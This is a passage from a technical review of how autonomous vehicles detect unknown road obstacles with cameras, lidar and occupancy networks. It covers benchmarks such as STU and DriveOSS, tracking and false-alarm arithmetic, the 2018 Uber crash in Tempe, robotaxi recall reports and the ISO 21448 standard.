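Objects365 has boxes for people and traffic cones, so YOLO-World had already learned the classes of many "unknown" objects in this benchmark. The pretraining data exclude images that also appear in COCO, which stops a detector from memorising test photographs, but they still include the classes.

The 45.5% therefore mostly shows how well the method finds familiar things that nobody named. That is still hard, as the 2.1% for plain "object" shows. But the score may reflect the breadth of the model's vocabulary more than any ability to handle novel objects, and it isn't directly comparable with PROB's score, because PROB learned from far fewer labelled classes.

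The benchmark still seems fair for deciding whether a given detector can handle horses, cones and strollers. A car approaching a horse needs to detect it, whether the detector learned about horses from nuScenes or from the web. *2COOOL* (2025), a workshop on hazards outside the label set, likewise presents web-scale knowledge as a possible way to identify objects that driving datasets never labelled.

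A test score is a less reliable guide to how the detector will handle objects that aren't in the test. If recall depends on vocabulary, a good score on pedestrians and cones will overstate recall on a new type of delivery robot or a twisted piece of lorry trailer. Sorting test objects by how often their names appear in the training captions would show whether recall falls as the names get rarer.

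Some evidence suggests that novelty matters less than expected. Mütze and colleagues also used an image generator to replace the Lost and Found obstacles with hybrid objects based on up to four random dictionary words, which presumably nobody has ever labelled. With the prompt "object", Grounding DINO found 84% of these hybrids, almost the same share as for the real obstacles. YOLO-World, with its best prompt, found 74% of the real obstacles but only 51% of the hybrids.

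However, the ordinary Faster R-CNN found 62% of the hybrids and only 21% of the real obstacles. Generated objects may be easier to detect, perhaps because they look like COCO classes or because the editing leaves traces. Real objects that are new to the world would make a better test, but they are inherently hard to collect.

### Box accuracy, speed and recall in recent tests

Even when prompted with the right names, untuned detectors can do poorly on unfamiliar kinds of images. *Unleashing the Capabilities of Large Vision-Language Models for Intelligent Perception* (2026) tested four of them on roadside infrastructure in Wuhan. The best, MM-Grounding DINO, had a mean average precision of 28.9 at an IoU of 0.5 and 18.0 over stricter thresholds. After training on labelled examples, the first figure rose to 83.1. The model card of *SAM 3* (2025) also recommends fine-tuning for niche domains.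 Fine-tuning requires labelled examples, however, so the objects it covers are no longer unknown.

Animals are hard to pick out in driving images too. *SearchAD* (2026) tested methods that search a large collection of such images for rare objects. None of its listed results for real horses reached 15% average precision. However, these methods retrieve whole images rather than draw boxes, and rarity alone lowers average precision.

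A detector's speed depends on its design. With late interaction, engineers can compute the text embeddings once and run the detector in the car without the text encoder, as Li and colleagues do. In *DECO-DETR*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) identify the computation required by designs that combine images and text as an obstacle to practical use.

General vision-language models, which produce text answers to questions about images, are slower still. In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) ran one with seven billion parameters on a high-end desktop graphics card. It took about 25 seconds per image at first and half a second after optimisation. A car at 100 km/h covers 14 metres in half a second. The model outputs only "normal" or "anomaly" and gives no box, so the team uses it to monitor the main driving system and trigger a fallback. With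 one form of compression, its recall was 47% on still images of road damage but 10.6% on video.

Models of this kind can draw boxes when asked, but not reliably. *WildRoadBench* (2026) tested a range of them on locating road damage in aerial photographs. One small model returned the same box in the middle of the picture regardless of the image, and others wrote paragraphs of analysis without giving a box.

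*TriO* (2026) tested most directly whether missing vocabulary is what limits these detectors, using recordings of rare objects lying on the road. The researchers first prompted the detectors with standard lists of words for ground and obstacles. They then looked through the scenes and added the exact names of the objects, which no car could do in traffic. Recall rose from 35% to 55% for Grounding DINO combined with SAM, and from 23% to 57% for OWLv2 with SAM. Missing words therefore explain many of the misses, but recall stayed below 60% even when the prompt named every object. Patchwork++, a lidar method that separates the ground from whatever stands on it and uses no words, reached 63%.

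## Finding unknown objects by their shape in lidar and depth

A lidar method that only separates the ground from whatever stands on it found more of the rare objects in *TriO* than detectors prompted with the objects' exact names did. This is possible because lidar measures positions directly. The scanner sends out laser pulses and times their reflections to produce a point cloud. If some of those points lie 40 cm above the road, something solid enough to reflect light is there, even if it isn't labelled in any training set.

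### From points to boxes

The classic method has three steps: remove the ground, group the remaining points and draw a box around each group.

To remove the ground, a program fits a surface to the lowest points and deletes everything close to it. With a margin of 15 cm, it also deletes a wooden board 5 cm thick. A smaller margin would keep the board, but also kerbs and bumps. Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) introduced a lidar dataset of road obstacles in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*. They say ground removal is sensitive to its settings and misses many smaller objects.

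Distant objects may not have enough points to form a group. One common scanner, the Ouster OS1-128, spreads 128 beams over 45 degrees. If the beams are evenly spaced, neighbouring beams are 6 cm apart at 10 metres and 31 cm apart at 50 metres. A box 30 cm tall therefore gets about one row of points at 50 metres. A cable across the road can pass between two beams at any distance. Dark objects, such as tyres, reflect less light, so at long range many pulses that hit them produce no measurable return.

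To group the points, the program has to decide whether two neighbours lie on the same object. Cen, Yun and colleagues (2021), in *Open-set 3D Object Detection*, use the angle at the farther point, between the laser beam and the line joining the two points:

$$\theta = \arccos\frac{L_{far}^2 + d^2 - L_{near}^2}{2\,d\,L_{far}}$$

L_far and L_near are the distances from the scanner to the two points, and d is the distance between them. On a surface that faces the scanner, θ is close to 90°. Where one object ends and another begins far behind it, θ is close to zero. The program therefore joins two points if θ is large enough. (The paper words the rule the other way round, but with this formula that would join a pedestrian to a distant wall.)

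Here are some values for beams 0.35° apart:

| Neighbouring points | Distance from scanner | θ |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, and a wall 4 m behind | 10 m | 1° |
| Pedestrian, and a parked car 30 cm behind | 10 m | 12° |
| Pedestrian, and a parked car 30 cm behind | 40 m | 39° |
| Pedestrian leaning on a parked car, 5 cm in front of it | 10 m | 51° |

With a cut-off of 20°, the program separates the pedestrian from the wall and from the nearby car, but merges the pedestrian with the car in the last two cases. A higher cut-off would separate them, but would also break up surfaces that slant away from the scanner, such as the side of a lorry.

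The last step is to fit a box, which encloses only the points that the scanner measured. If the scanner is behind a 5-metre van and gets returns from only its rear metre, a tight box has an IoU of at most 0.2 with a box around the whole van. This is one reason tests of unknown objects in lidar often use an IoU threshold as low as 0.1.

Cameras can supply depth too, either from a network's estimate or from the shift of an object between two lenses. With two lenses, the error in depth grows with the square of the distance Z:

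$$\Delta Z \approx \frac{Z^2}{f\,B}\,\Delta s$$

Here f is the focal length in pixels, B is the distance between the lenses and Δs is the error in the measured shift. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, lenses 30 cm apart and an error of a quarter of a pixel, depth is off by 8 cm at 10 metres and by about 2 metres at 50 metres. Camera depth can therefore help with nearby obstacles, as in UNCOVER's filter for shadows and road markings, but the error is too large to pick out a distant cardboard box.

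### Learning to group points

Clustering by position also boxes every bush, pole and wall. Wong, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying Unknown Instances for Autonomous Driving*, trained a network called OSIS to group points and to sort the known from the unknown. The network gives every point a feature vector and learns to make the vectors similar for points on the same object, whatever its class. It first assigns points to the known objects and to the road. It then clusters the leftover points by a mixture of position x and features φ:

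$$d_{ij}^2 = \beta\,\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2 + (1-\beta)\,\lVert \phi_i - \phi_j\rVert^2$$

The features help separate objects that are too close together to tell apart by position. A pedestrian and the car behind them may be only 5 cm apart, but their points can have very different features.

OSIS was tested on two private datasets. TOR4D has four labelled classes (vehicle, pedestrian, motorbike and road) and 10,127 labelled unknown objects in its test set. Rare4D has 289 rarer objects, including forklifts, tractors and horses. An object counts as found if the predicted group of points has an IoU above 0.5 with the true one.

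| Method | Recall, TOR4D | Recall, Rare4D |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering by position | 54.8% | 53.7% |
| Clustering by learned features | 69.1% | 62.8% |
| OSIS | 71.3% | 66.5% |

On the validation images, Wong and colleagues also used the true labels to remove every known point, leaving grouping as the only task. Grouping the remaining points by position alone recovered 63.9% of the unknown objects, while using both position and features recovered 79.6%.

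These rates are high, but the team did not measure precision because annotators had labelled only objects that could be removed from the scene. When Cen and colleagues adapted OSIS to draw boxes, its average precision for unknown objects was 1.1 on both of their datasets, and it marked trees and walls as unknown objects.

Three years after OSIS, the survey *Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2022) described object-level anomaly detection in lidar as "just gaining momentum". Newer networks differ from earlier ones mainly in how they identify unknown points. For example, *Open-Set LiDAR Panoptic Segmentation Guided by Uncertainty-Aware Learning* estimates the evidence for the known classes and looks for unknown objects where it is weak. Clusters can also replace human labels in training. *UNION* (2024) trains a lidar detector on automatically generated boxes and uses plain clustering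 as a baseline, but its test covers vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists rather than debris.

### Open-set detectors on KITTI

Cen and colleagues started from SECOND, a lidar detector that predicts three-dimensional boxes. SECOND placed two "pedestrian" boxes and one "cyclist" box on a golf cart, a class it was not trained to detect. Relabelling all three as "unknown" would leave three badly fitting boxes on one object.

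Their method, MLUC, uses such boxes only as hints about where to look. It gives each known class a fixed reference point m in feature space and adds up the distances from a box's feature vector f to all C of them:

$$EDS = \sum_{t=1}^{C} \lVert f - m_t \rVert$$

With three classes, the reference points are (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3). If a box's features match the first class exactly, its distances to the three points add up to 8.5. For a box at (1, 1, 1), equally far from all three, they add up to 7.3. A low sum therefore suggests an unknown object. MLUC picks a random lidar point in each box with a low sum, clusters outwards from it to a radius of 4 or 5 metres, and draws a new box around the result. If several new boxes overlap, it keeps the largest.

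The first test used lidar scans from an industrial park, with golf carts and forklifts as the unknown classes. MLUC's average precision for them was 13.2, compared with 3.0 for relabelling low-confidence boxes and 61.7 for a detector trained with labels for both classes. Without the clustering step, MLUC scored 8.3. The second test used KITTI, with cars, pedestrians and cyclists as known classes and vans and trucks as unknown, and MLUC scored 9.7. In both tests, MLUC could find only objects on which SECOND had already drawn a box.

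Vans and trucks resemble cars, so Choi, Um and Jeong (2024), in *UOD*, chose harder objects. They tested four detectors on KITTI's "misc" class and on objects cut out of nuScenes scans and pasted into KITTI scenes. They also trained improved versions by pasting chairs, desks, tables, bookshelves and beds from indoor scans into the training scenes as an extra class, and by adding an objectness score. The table gives recall for SECOND before and after this training, counting up to 500 boxes per scene with any label:

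| Unknown objects | IoU of 0.1 | IoU of 0.25 | IoU of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI "misc" | 70% → 82% | 36% → 49% | 9% → 24% |
| Debris | 29% → 44% | 11% → 32% | 3% → 15% |
| Traffic barriers | 23% → 36% | 2% → 23% | 0% → 14% |
| Animals | 17% → 38% | 2% → 17% | 0% → 4% |

The 70% recall falls when detections must overlap more with the true box. In one example, the detector SECOND put a pedestrian-sized box on a larger object, which may be enough for braking but not for steering around it.

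The "misc" results are flawed because Choi and colleagues resized half of the pasted furniture to match boxes from the "misc" class, which gave the detector information about the test objects' sizes during training. Most of the improvement at an IoU of 0.1 came after they added the resized furniture. The pasted test objects avoid this problem, but they come from nuScenes, which used a 32-beam scanner, while KITTI used a 64-beam one. A pasted animal therefore has fewer points than a real one would have in a KITTI scan.

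### OS-Det3D: lidar as a teacher for cameras

Many cars have cameras but no lidar. *Towards Camera Open-set 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving Scenarios* (He, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents OS-Det3D, a system that trains a camera detector in two stages to find unknown objects. It uses lidar only during training.

In the first stage, a lidar network called ODN3D learns to propose boxes for objects of any class. It predicts how well each box fits, based on the error in its centre O and in V, which combines its size and direction:

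$$s_{obj} = \sqrt{e^{-\lVert O-\hat O\rVert^2/2\tau_1}\; e^{-\lVert V-\hat V\rVert^2/2\tau_2}}$$

The constant τ₁ is 0.5 and τ₂ is 0.05. A box with an error of 0.5 in its centre and 0.2 in its size and direction should get a score of 0.72. As in *NEST*, the method assumes that a good fit looks similar for known and unknown objects.

The second stage selects training examples for the camera detector. It drops proposals that overlap labelled known objects and keeps the best 30 in each scene. It then measures how strongly the camera detector's features respond at each place, which indicates resemblance to a known class, and computes

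$$s = s_{obj}\,(1 - s_{response})$$

An unlabelled distant car might have a fit of 0.9 and a response of 0.8, which gives it a score of 0.18. A trailer with a fit of 0.7 and a response of 0.2 scores 0.56. The ten highest-scoring boxes become pseudo-labels for "unknown", and the camera detector, BEVFormer, trains on them together with the real labels.

He and colleagues tested on two splits of nuScenes. In split 1, the known classes were cars, pedestrians and bicycles. The 70,796 unknown test objects were barriers, construction vehicles, trucks, buses, trailers, motorcycles, traffic cones and debris. Split 2 moved barriers and construction vehicles to the known classes, which left 41,426 unknown objects. They calculated average recall from matches within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres of an object's centre.

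| Camera detector | Unknown recall, split 1 | Unknown recall, split 2 | Unknown average precision, split 1 | Unknown average precision, split 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer with OW-DETR's pseudo-labels | 0.3% | 1.0% | 0 | 0 |
| BEVFormer with an ordinary lidar proposer | 16.7% | 25.9% | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| OS-Det3D | 23.2% | 31.8% | 0.7 | 4.2 |
| BEVFormer with labels for all classes | 52.5% | 52.3% | 20.5 | 42.6 |

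Lidar clearly produces better pseudo-labels than camera features, and average precision on the known classes did not fall. But average precision on unknown objects is still so low that most of the high-ranking "unknown" boxes must be wrong or duplicates. The unknown objects, which included trucks, cones and buses, were also present but unlabelled in the training scenes, so the lidar network could find them there.

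On split 2, the lidar network alone had an average recall of 56.4% for unknown objects, but OS-Det3D's camera detector kept little more than half of that.

On KITTI, where the team tested only the lidar network, it found many more vans and trucks than earlier methods:

| Lidar detector | Unknown recall | Unknown average precision |
|---|---|---|
| OSIS | 31.0% | 1.1 |
| MLUC | 50.0% | 9.7 |
| ODN3D | 74.4% | 3.0 |
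| ODN3D, with known objects filtered out | 74.4% | 33.2 |
| SECOND trained with labels for vans and trucks | 94.3% | 76.4 |

ODN3D's score of 33.2 depends on a filter that uses the test set's labels to delete every box on a known object. A car on the road has no such labels, so 3.0 is the fairer figure, and it is lower than MLUC's. ODN3D finds objects well but doesn't identify which of them are unknown.

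### Real obstacles in STU

Vans and trucks are poor substitutes for a bucket or a chair in the road. Nekrasov and colleagues recorded 70 sequences with such objects, using eight cameras and a 128-beam lidar. In two of the sequences, they came across the objects while driving on public roads. They staged the other 68 on a quiet road, where one person placed objects such as chairs and computer monitors, two watched for traffic and a fourth drove past at up to 50 km/h. The team chose objects that did not appear in the training scans, even unlabelled.

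The test scores only objects within 50 metres that have at least five lidar points. Even so, a typical scan has about 100,000 points, of which a few dozen belong to an unknown object. The team applied several methods to Mask4Former-3D, a network that gives every lidar point a class:

| Method | Average precision, points | Objects found | False objects per correct one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest raw class score | 1.0 | 26.1% | about 89 |
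| "Unknown" class trained on leftover objects | 3.9 | 17.6% | about 18 |
| Three networks combined | 5.2 | 16.8% | about 12 |

The last column is calculated from the published recall and F1 scores. The method that finds the most objects would be useless in traffic because it would report an obstacle almost everywhere. The network often labeled larger objects as pedestrians or vehicles, and it confidently classified one chair as "other vehicle".

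By 2026, results on individual points were far better. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*, reached an average precision of 61.3 on the STU test set. Their program makes artificial obstacles out of the road itself:

1. It picks a random patch of road and computes Perlin noise over it, a smooth random pattern that computer graphics artists use for landscapes.
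2. It raises the points where the noise is highest, which produces a bump.
3. It keeps the largest connected group of raised points and labels it "unknown".

The bumps have no consistent shape, so the network can't simply memorise a few kinds of obstacle. The network also has two outputs per known class, one for and one against, and computes the score

$$S = W \cdot \log\frac{\sum_{i} e^{s_i^{+}} + \sum_{i} e^{s_i^{-}}}{\sum_{i} e^{s_i^{+}}}$$

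The logarithm is close to zero when the outputs against the known classes are negligible, and 2.3 when their sum is nine times that of the other outputs. Roads and buildings supply most of the points, and the learned weight W corrects for this imbalance between classes. In one example, an ordinary network labelled an armchair "road", while the new score marked it as unknown.

As with pixels, a good score on points doesn't guarantee that the method finds small objects.

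### DriveOSS

STU contains only clear daytime scenes. *DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, 2026) adds scenes at night and in cloud, rain and snow. It has 12,661 lidar scans from 52 sequences, 33 of which contain unknown objects. These objects include cardboard boxes, office chairs, ladders, backpacks, shopping carts and fallen signs. The team placed some on or beside the road and came across others during normal driving.

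The annotators identified outliers by position as well as class. An object outside the 19 known classes is an outlier if it stands on or right next to a drivable surface. A bench or bin far from the road is not scored. This rule resembles the one behind ADOS and settles much of the argument about what should count as an unknown object.

The models train only on scenes without outliers and are tested on three tasks: labelling known classes, ranking points by how unusual they are, and doing both at once. For the combined task, each method uses the cut-off that catches 95% of outlier points in the validation scenes and keeps it for new scenes. The table shows results on the test scenes. IoU here compares sets of points instead of boxes, and FPR95 is calculated as in the pixel tests, but over points.

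| Model and score | Mean IoU, known classes only | Mean IoU, known classes in the combined task | AUROC | FPR95 | Average precision, outliers | IoU, outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIDO | 41.0 | 23.0 | 91.7 | 32.7 | 4.4 | 1.1 |
| LCPS with entropy, lidar only | 33.8 | 20.8 | 79.8 | 47.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| LCPS with entropy, lidar and camera | 34.0 | 17.4 | 78.7 | 54.4 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Mask4Former-3D with RbA | 31.1 | 9.6 | 67.9 | 100 | 12.6 | 0.3 |

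LIDO, a 2026 network that jointly labels known classes and scores unusual points, is the best overall. Its outlier IoU is only 1.1% despite an AUROC of 91.7 because outliers are rare, at about 300 points per test scan. If a scan has 100,000 scored points, LIDO detects 285 of the outlier points at its FPR95 cut-off and wrongly flags about 32,600 others, which gives an IoU of 285 out of roughly 32,900, or 0.9%. These false alarms also lower the mean IoU of the known classes by 18 points.

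Requiring 95% of outlier points to be flagged makes the result look especially bad. A stricter cut-off would miss more of each object but raise far fewer false alarms, and an obstacle with half of its points flagged is still easy to notice. Mask4Former-3D has the highest average precision because its most confident flags are more often right, but it reaches 95% only by flagging every known point as well. Yan and colleagues did not test Li's artificial bumps, which would be the obvious next experiment.

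Adding a camera raised Mask4Former-3D's mean IoU on known classes from 35.0 to 48.4 in scenes without outliers, but lowered it from 31.1 to 28.5 in the test scenes. There, the model also ranked outliers less accurately with all five scores. The camera features may depend more on how familiar places look.

LIDO also introduces its own test, which inserts computer models of objects into real lidar scans and adjusts the number and brightness of their points to suit each scanner. But Yan and colleagues argue that inserted objects can't fully reproduce real reflections and noise.

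### Occupancy prediction

A network can predict which parts of the space around the car are filled, instead of predicting boxes or labelled points. Engineers divide the space into small cubes, and the network marks each one as free or occupied and gives the occupied ones a class. A region 80 metres long, 80 wide and 6.4 high contains 640,000 cubes with 40 cm sides. This method suits objects that fit badly in a box, such as a lorry with a ladder sticking out at the back.

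Designers can add a "general object" label for unknown things. During training, this label covers cubes of space filled by objects outside the named classes. The model should then mark the space filled by a mattress on the road as occupied and give it that label.

A network can find the mattress without labelling it correctly. Suppose the mattress fills 20 cubes, and the network marks 18 of them as occupied, labelling six "general object" and 12 "car". If it makes no other mistakes, its IoU is 90% for occupied space but only 30% for the general-object label. The vehicle still has the location of nearly the whole obstacle. If the network had marked those 12 cubes as free instead, the general-object IoU would still be 30%, but the error would be much more serious.

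Occupancy networks learn the general-object label from examples, so they may also miss objects unlike those examples. Li and colleagues note that the leftover objects in driving datasets are mostly things like rubbish bins, parking meters and lamps, and that networks trained on them do poorly on other objects. In STU, a network trained with such leftovers as its "unknown" class found fewer than a fifth of the obstacles, though that test used lidar points rather than cubes. Yan and colleagues plan to extend DriveOSS to test occupancy.

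### A plastic bag or a rock

A full rubbish bag and a rock of the same size produce similar clusters of points. DriveOSS labels foam blocks, rubbish bags and metal barriers all as "outlier", so a detector could score perfectly on it without distinguishing which of them a car can safely hit. Reflection strength gives some information about the material, but it also varies with distance, angle and how wet the surface is. The DriveOSS scans taken in rain have visibly fewer returns from the road.

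An object's shape also gives little information about its movement. A deer walking at 1.5 metres per second moves 7.5 cm between scans when the scanner runs 20 times per second. At 50 metres, that is about a quarter of the gap between neighbouring beams, so the program has to follow the cluster over many scans to measure its speed. Both STU and DriveOSS contain sequences, but their published baselines use single scans.

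The car can't predict what a stationary deer will do next from the deer's speed alone, however accurately it measures it. It also needs at least a rough category, such as "animal", which has to come from learned shapes or from the camera.

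## What the vehicle does with an unknown object

Before the car slows for a deer that the detector has found, other programs have to work out where the deer is going and whether the car should change its path. The effect of a detection error depends on how those programs handle it.

### From a box to a braking decision

A tracker links boxes from successive frames that seem to belong to the same object, and estimates the object's speed and direction. A prediction program uses the object's label and past movement to estimate where it will be over the next few seconds. For example, it may predict that an object labelled as a car will stay in its lane. A planner then chooses a path and speed that keep the vehicle clear of the predicted positions.

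The tracker needs time to measure speed. If each position has a typical error of σ, the speed calculated from two positions measured Δt apart has a typical error of

$$\sigma_v = \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}{\Delta t}$$

With a position error of 10 cm, estimating speed from two frames a tenth of a second apart gives an error of 1.4 metres per second, which is about walking pace. A tracker that has just started following a deer therefore can't distinguish standing from walking. Using positions one second apart reduces the error to 0.14 metres per second.

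Suppose a car is travelling at 72 km/h, or 20 metres per second. A deer 60 metres ahead and 4 metres to the side is walking towards the car's path at 1.5 metres per second. When the car arrives three seconds later, the deer has walked 4.5 metres and is in the way. The car's response might depend on the detector's output as follows:

| Detector's output | Predicted movement | Response |
|---|---|---|
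| "Horse" | Keeps walking into the path | Brakes |
| "Bicycle" | Rides along its own lane | Drives on |
| "Unknown", with its measured speed | Keeps walking into the path | Brakes |
| "Unknown", assumed to be stationary | Stays beside the path | Drives on |
| No box | None | Drives on |
| False "unknown" box on a shadow in the lane | Stays in the lane | Brakes needlessly |

A wrong label does no harm if the object's assigned and true classes move in similar ways. Correctly labeling an object "unknown" doesn't help if the prediction program treats all unknown objects as stationary. If the detector draws no box around an object, later programs can't account for it unless a separate system, such as occupancy prediction, detects that something fills the space.

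If the car brakes at once, it can stop within the 60 metres by slowing at 3.3 metres per second squared, which is firm but ordinary braking. If it waits 1.5 seconds, it has 30 metres left and must brake twice as hard.

### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

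Uber's software had classes for vehicles, pedestrians and bicyclists, plus "other" for unknown objects. The woman the car hit was therefore an unusual example of a known class, but the software treated her as unknown several times. It first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 110 metres away.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
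| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

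Each time the label changed, the software stopped using the woman's earlier positions to predict her path. It usually treated her as stationary after a change. When a "vehicle" or "bicycle" label lasted long enough, it predicted that she would travel along the lane like traffic. It never predicted that she would keep crossing. The software predicted no destination for objects labelled "other" and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

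Even the correct label might not have been enough. The software assigned no destination to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, although it could use their measured speed to predict a crossing if it kept the "pedestrian" label long enough.

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software detected an emergency, defined as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. It then delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and searched for another path. Uber had introduced this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After the delay, the software would brake up to its limits only if that could still prevent the collision. Braking could no longer do so, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 63 km/h.

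By a rough calculation, the wrong predictions probably mattered more than the one-second delay. Within its braking limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop, a distance it covered in just over two seconds at the speed it was travelling. If the software had predicted the crossing when it first labelled the pedestrian a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car could have stopped in time. If it had braked within the same limits 1.2 seconds before impact, without the delay, it would still have hit her at 50 to 55 km/h.

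The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety driver looking at a phone instead of watching the road. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, among other factors. Uber had switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it can't avoid a crash. The company told investigators that the new software would have identified the woman correctly and begun braking more than four seconds before impact, according to Fortune (2019). The crash is too old to show how current vehicles behave, but any system that predicts movement from labels needs a way to handle label changes.

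### Recalls over towed trucks, poles and chains

When a company recalls vehicles in the United States, it files a description of the defect with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In several filings about unusual objects, robotaxi companies attribute the problems to different parts of the system.

In December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle. The tow truck drove on, and a second Waymo car hit the same pickup a few minutes later. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), which covers 444 vehicles, Waymo attributes the collisions to its software, which may have incorrectly predicted how the towed vehicle would move. Waymo does not report a failure to detect the pickup.

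Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, had described a similar error in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023). One of its cars was following an articulated bus in San Francisco when the rear section hid the front. The software assumed that the hidden front section was still moving forward and pulling the rear along, but the bus was slowing down, and the car braked too late. Cruise also blamed prediction, since the software had initially detected both sections.

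The May 2024 collision with a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley is closer to a classification error. Waymo explains in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) that its perception software could give a pole a low "damage score", presumably an estimate of the harm a collision would do. The car therefore detected the pole but did not treat it as something to avoid. Waymo also blamed its map, which had no hard road edge between the pole and the drivable surface. The recall covered 672 vehicles, and Waymo updated the software and the map.

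The cause is less clear for collisions with chains and gates. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 vehicles and lists 16 collisions with such barriers between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which caused injuries. Waymo attributes them to how the software detected the object or how it responded, without saying which applied to each collision. Detection may well be difficult, since a chain is thin enough to pass between lidar beams and most of a box around it is background. But NHTSA wrote to Waymo in 2024 that several of the incidents under investigation involved "clearly visible objects" that a competent driver would be expected to avoid. The agency closed the investigation in July 2025, citing the pole and chain recalls, according to The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025).

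Calculating a failure rate from the 16 collisions would require knowing how many chains and gates the cars encountered and avoided. Waymo says its new software made such collisions much less likely but gives no figure.

Two 2026 recalls concern hazards that are hard to enclose in a bounding box. In June, a driverless car from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, drove through heavy smoke into a fire scene, then braked hard and tried to steer away. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) attributes this to a possible failure to detect and respond to heavy smoke, which involves both detection and planning. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a problem only with the response. On faster roads, a car that had detected a possibly impassable flooded lane might slow down without stopping.

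Waymo's construction-zone recalls differ in that they involve familiar objects, signs and cones, but the car also has to recognise that together they mean the road is closed. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes cars that drove past ramp closure signs or between cones into closed motorway lanes. The company attributes this to a failure to recognise the construction zone, a misplaced priority on avoiding other hazards, or both. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports 11 more closed-lane incidents in October and November, after the software update, without collisions, and a recall of all 4,488 vehicles. Waymo has suspended motorway trips while it works on a remedy.

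### The cost of a false box

A car that brakes for every doubtful object can cause crashes. Zoox reported two incidents in April 2024 in which its test vehicles braked unnecessarily hard and motorcycles hit them from behind. One vehicle had braked for a cyclist beside it, and the other had wrongly predicted a collision with the motorcycle. In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2024), Cruise listed eight collisions that might be related to unexpected braking and named a misperceived risk ahead as one possible cause. None of these cases is known to involve a false "unknown" box, but such a box in the car's lane could also cause unnecessary braking.

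Suppose a detector draws a false "unknown" box in the car's path once in 10,000 frames. At 10 frames a second, the car gets a false alarm about every 17 minutes, or 3.6 times an hour. If a real unknown object blocks its lane once in 100 hours, there are 360 false alarms for each real one, and precision on unknown objects is about 0.3%. A fleet of 4,488 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would have about 160,000 false alarms a day.

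Tracking can reduce this number by requiring the box to appear in several consecutive frames before the car reacts. Let r be the chance that a new false box appears in a given frame, q the chance that it is still there in the next one, f the number of frames per second and k the number of consecutive frames required. The average time between false alarms is roughly

$$T = \frac{1}{f\,r\,q^{\,k-1}}$$

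If false boxes are independent from frame to frame, q is at most r, which is 0.0001. In practice q may be much higher, because a shadow that looks like an object in one frame will probably still look like one a tenth of a second later.

| Consecutive frames required | Independent errors | Half persist into the next frame | 90% persist into the next frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 minutes | 17 minutes | 17 minutes |
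| 2 | 116 days | 33 minutes | 19 minutes |
| 3 | about 3,200 years | 67 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 5 | practically never | 4.4 hours | 25 minutes |

Tracking is very effective against random flicker but does little about a persistent shadow or road marking. A second kind of evidence, such as lidar points above the road surface, should help more with those.

Confirmation also delays the response to real objects. If a detector boxes a mattress with probability p in each frame, independently of the others, the average wait for k boxes in a row is

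$$N = \frac{1-p^k}{p^k(1-p)}$$

frames. For three in a row, this is 3.7 frames if the detector boxes the mattress 90% of the time, 14 frames at 50% and 155 frames at 20%. At 72 km/h, the car travels 7, 28 and 310 metres in that time. A looser rule, such as three of the last five frames, would shorten the wait but let through more false alarms. No such rule helps if the detector misses the mattress in every frame.

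Published detectors often produce far more false boxes than in this example. PLUM produces about one false "unknown" per driving image, which would mean about ten a second at ten images a second. Not all of these would be in the car's path, but engineers would have to use a much stricter cut-off in a vehicle, which would lower unknown recall.

### What standards and regulations require

ISO 21448, published in 2022, is the main international standard for hazards that arise when a driving system has no fault but its design can't handle a situation. One example is a detector that works as intended but has never learned to recognise wheelchairs. The standard divides driving scenarios into four groups by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers have to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios, search for unknown ones, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable.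 They can search with road tests and varied simulations, and they should keep monitoring vehicles after release.

An unknown hazardous scenario is one that the developers haven't thought of. A scenario can be known even if it includes an object that is unknown to the detector. For example, a detector may not know what a stroller is, but an engineer can easily think of one on the road and test for it.

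The standard lets developers set and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk, and it prescribes no detection rate for unknown objects. To show with 95% confidence that a type of collision happens less than once per million kilometres, for example, a company must drive about three million kilometres without one. A software update can weaken that evidence, because the distance was driven with the old version.

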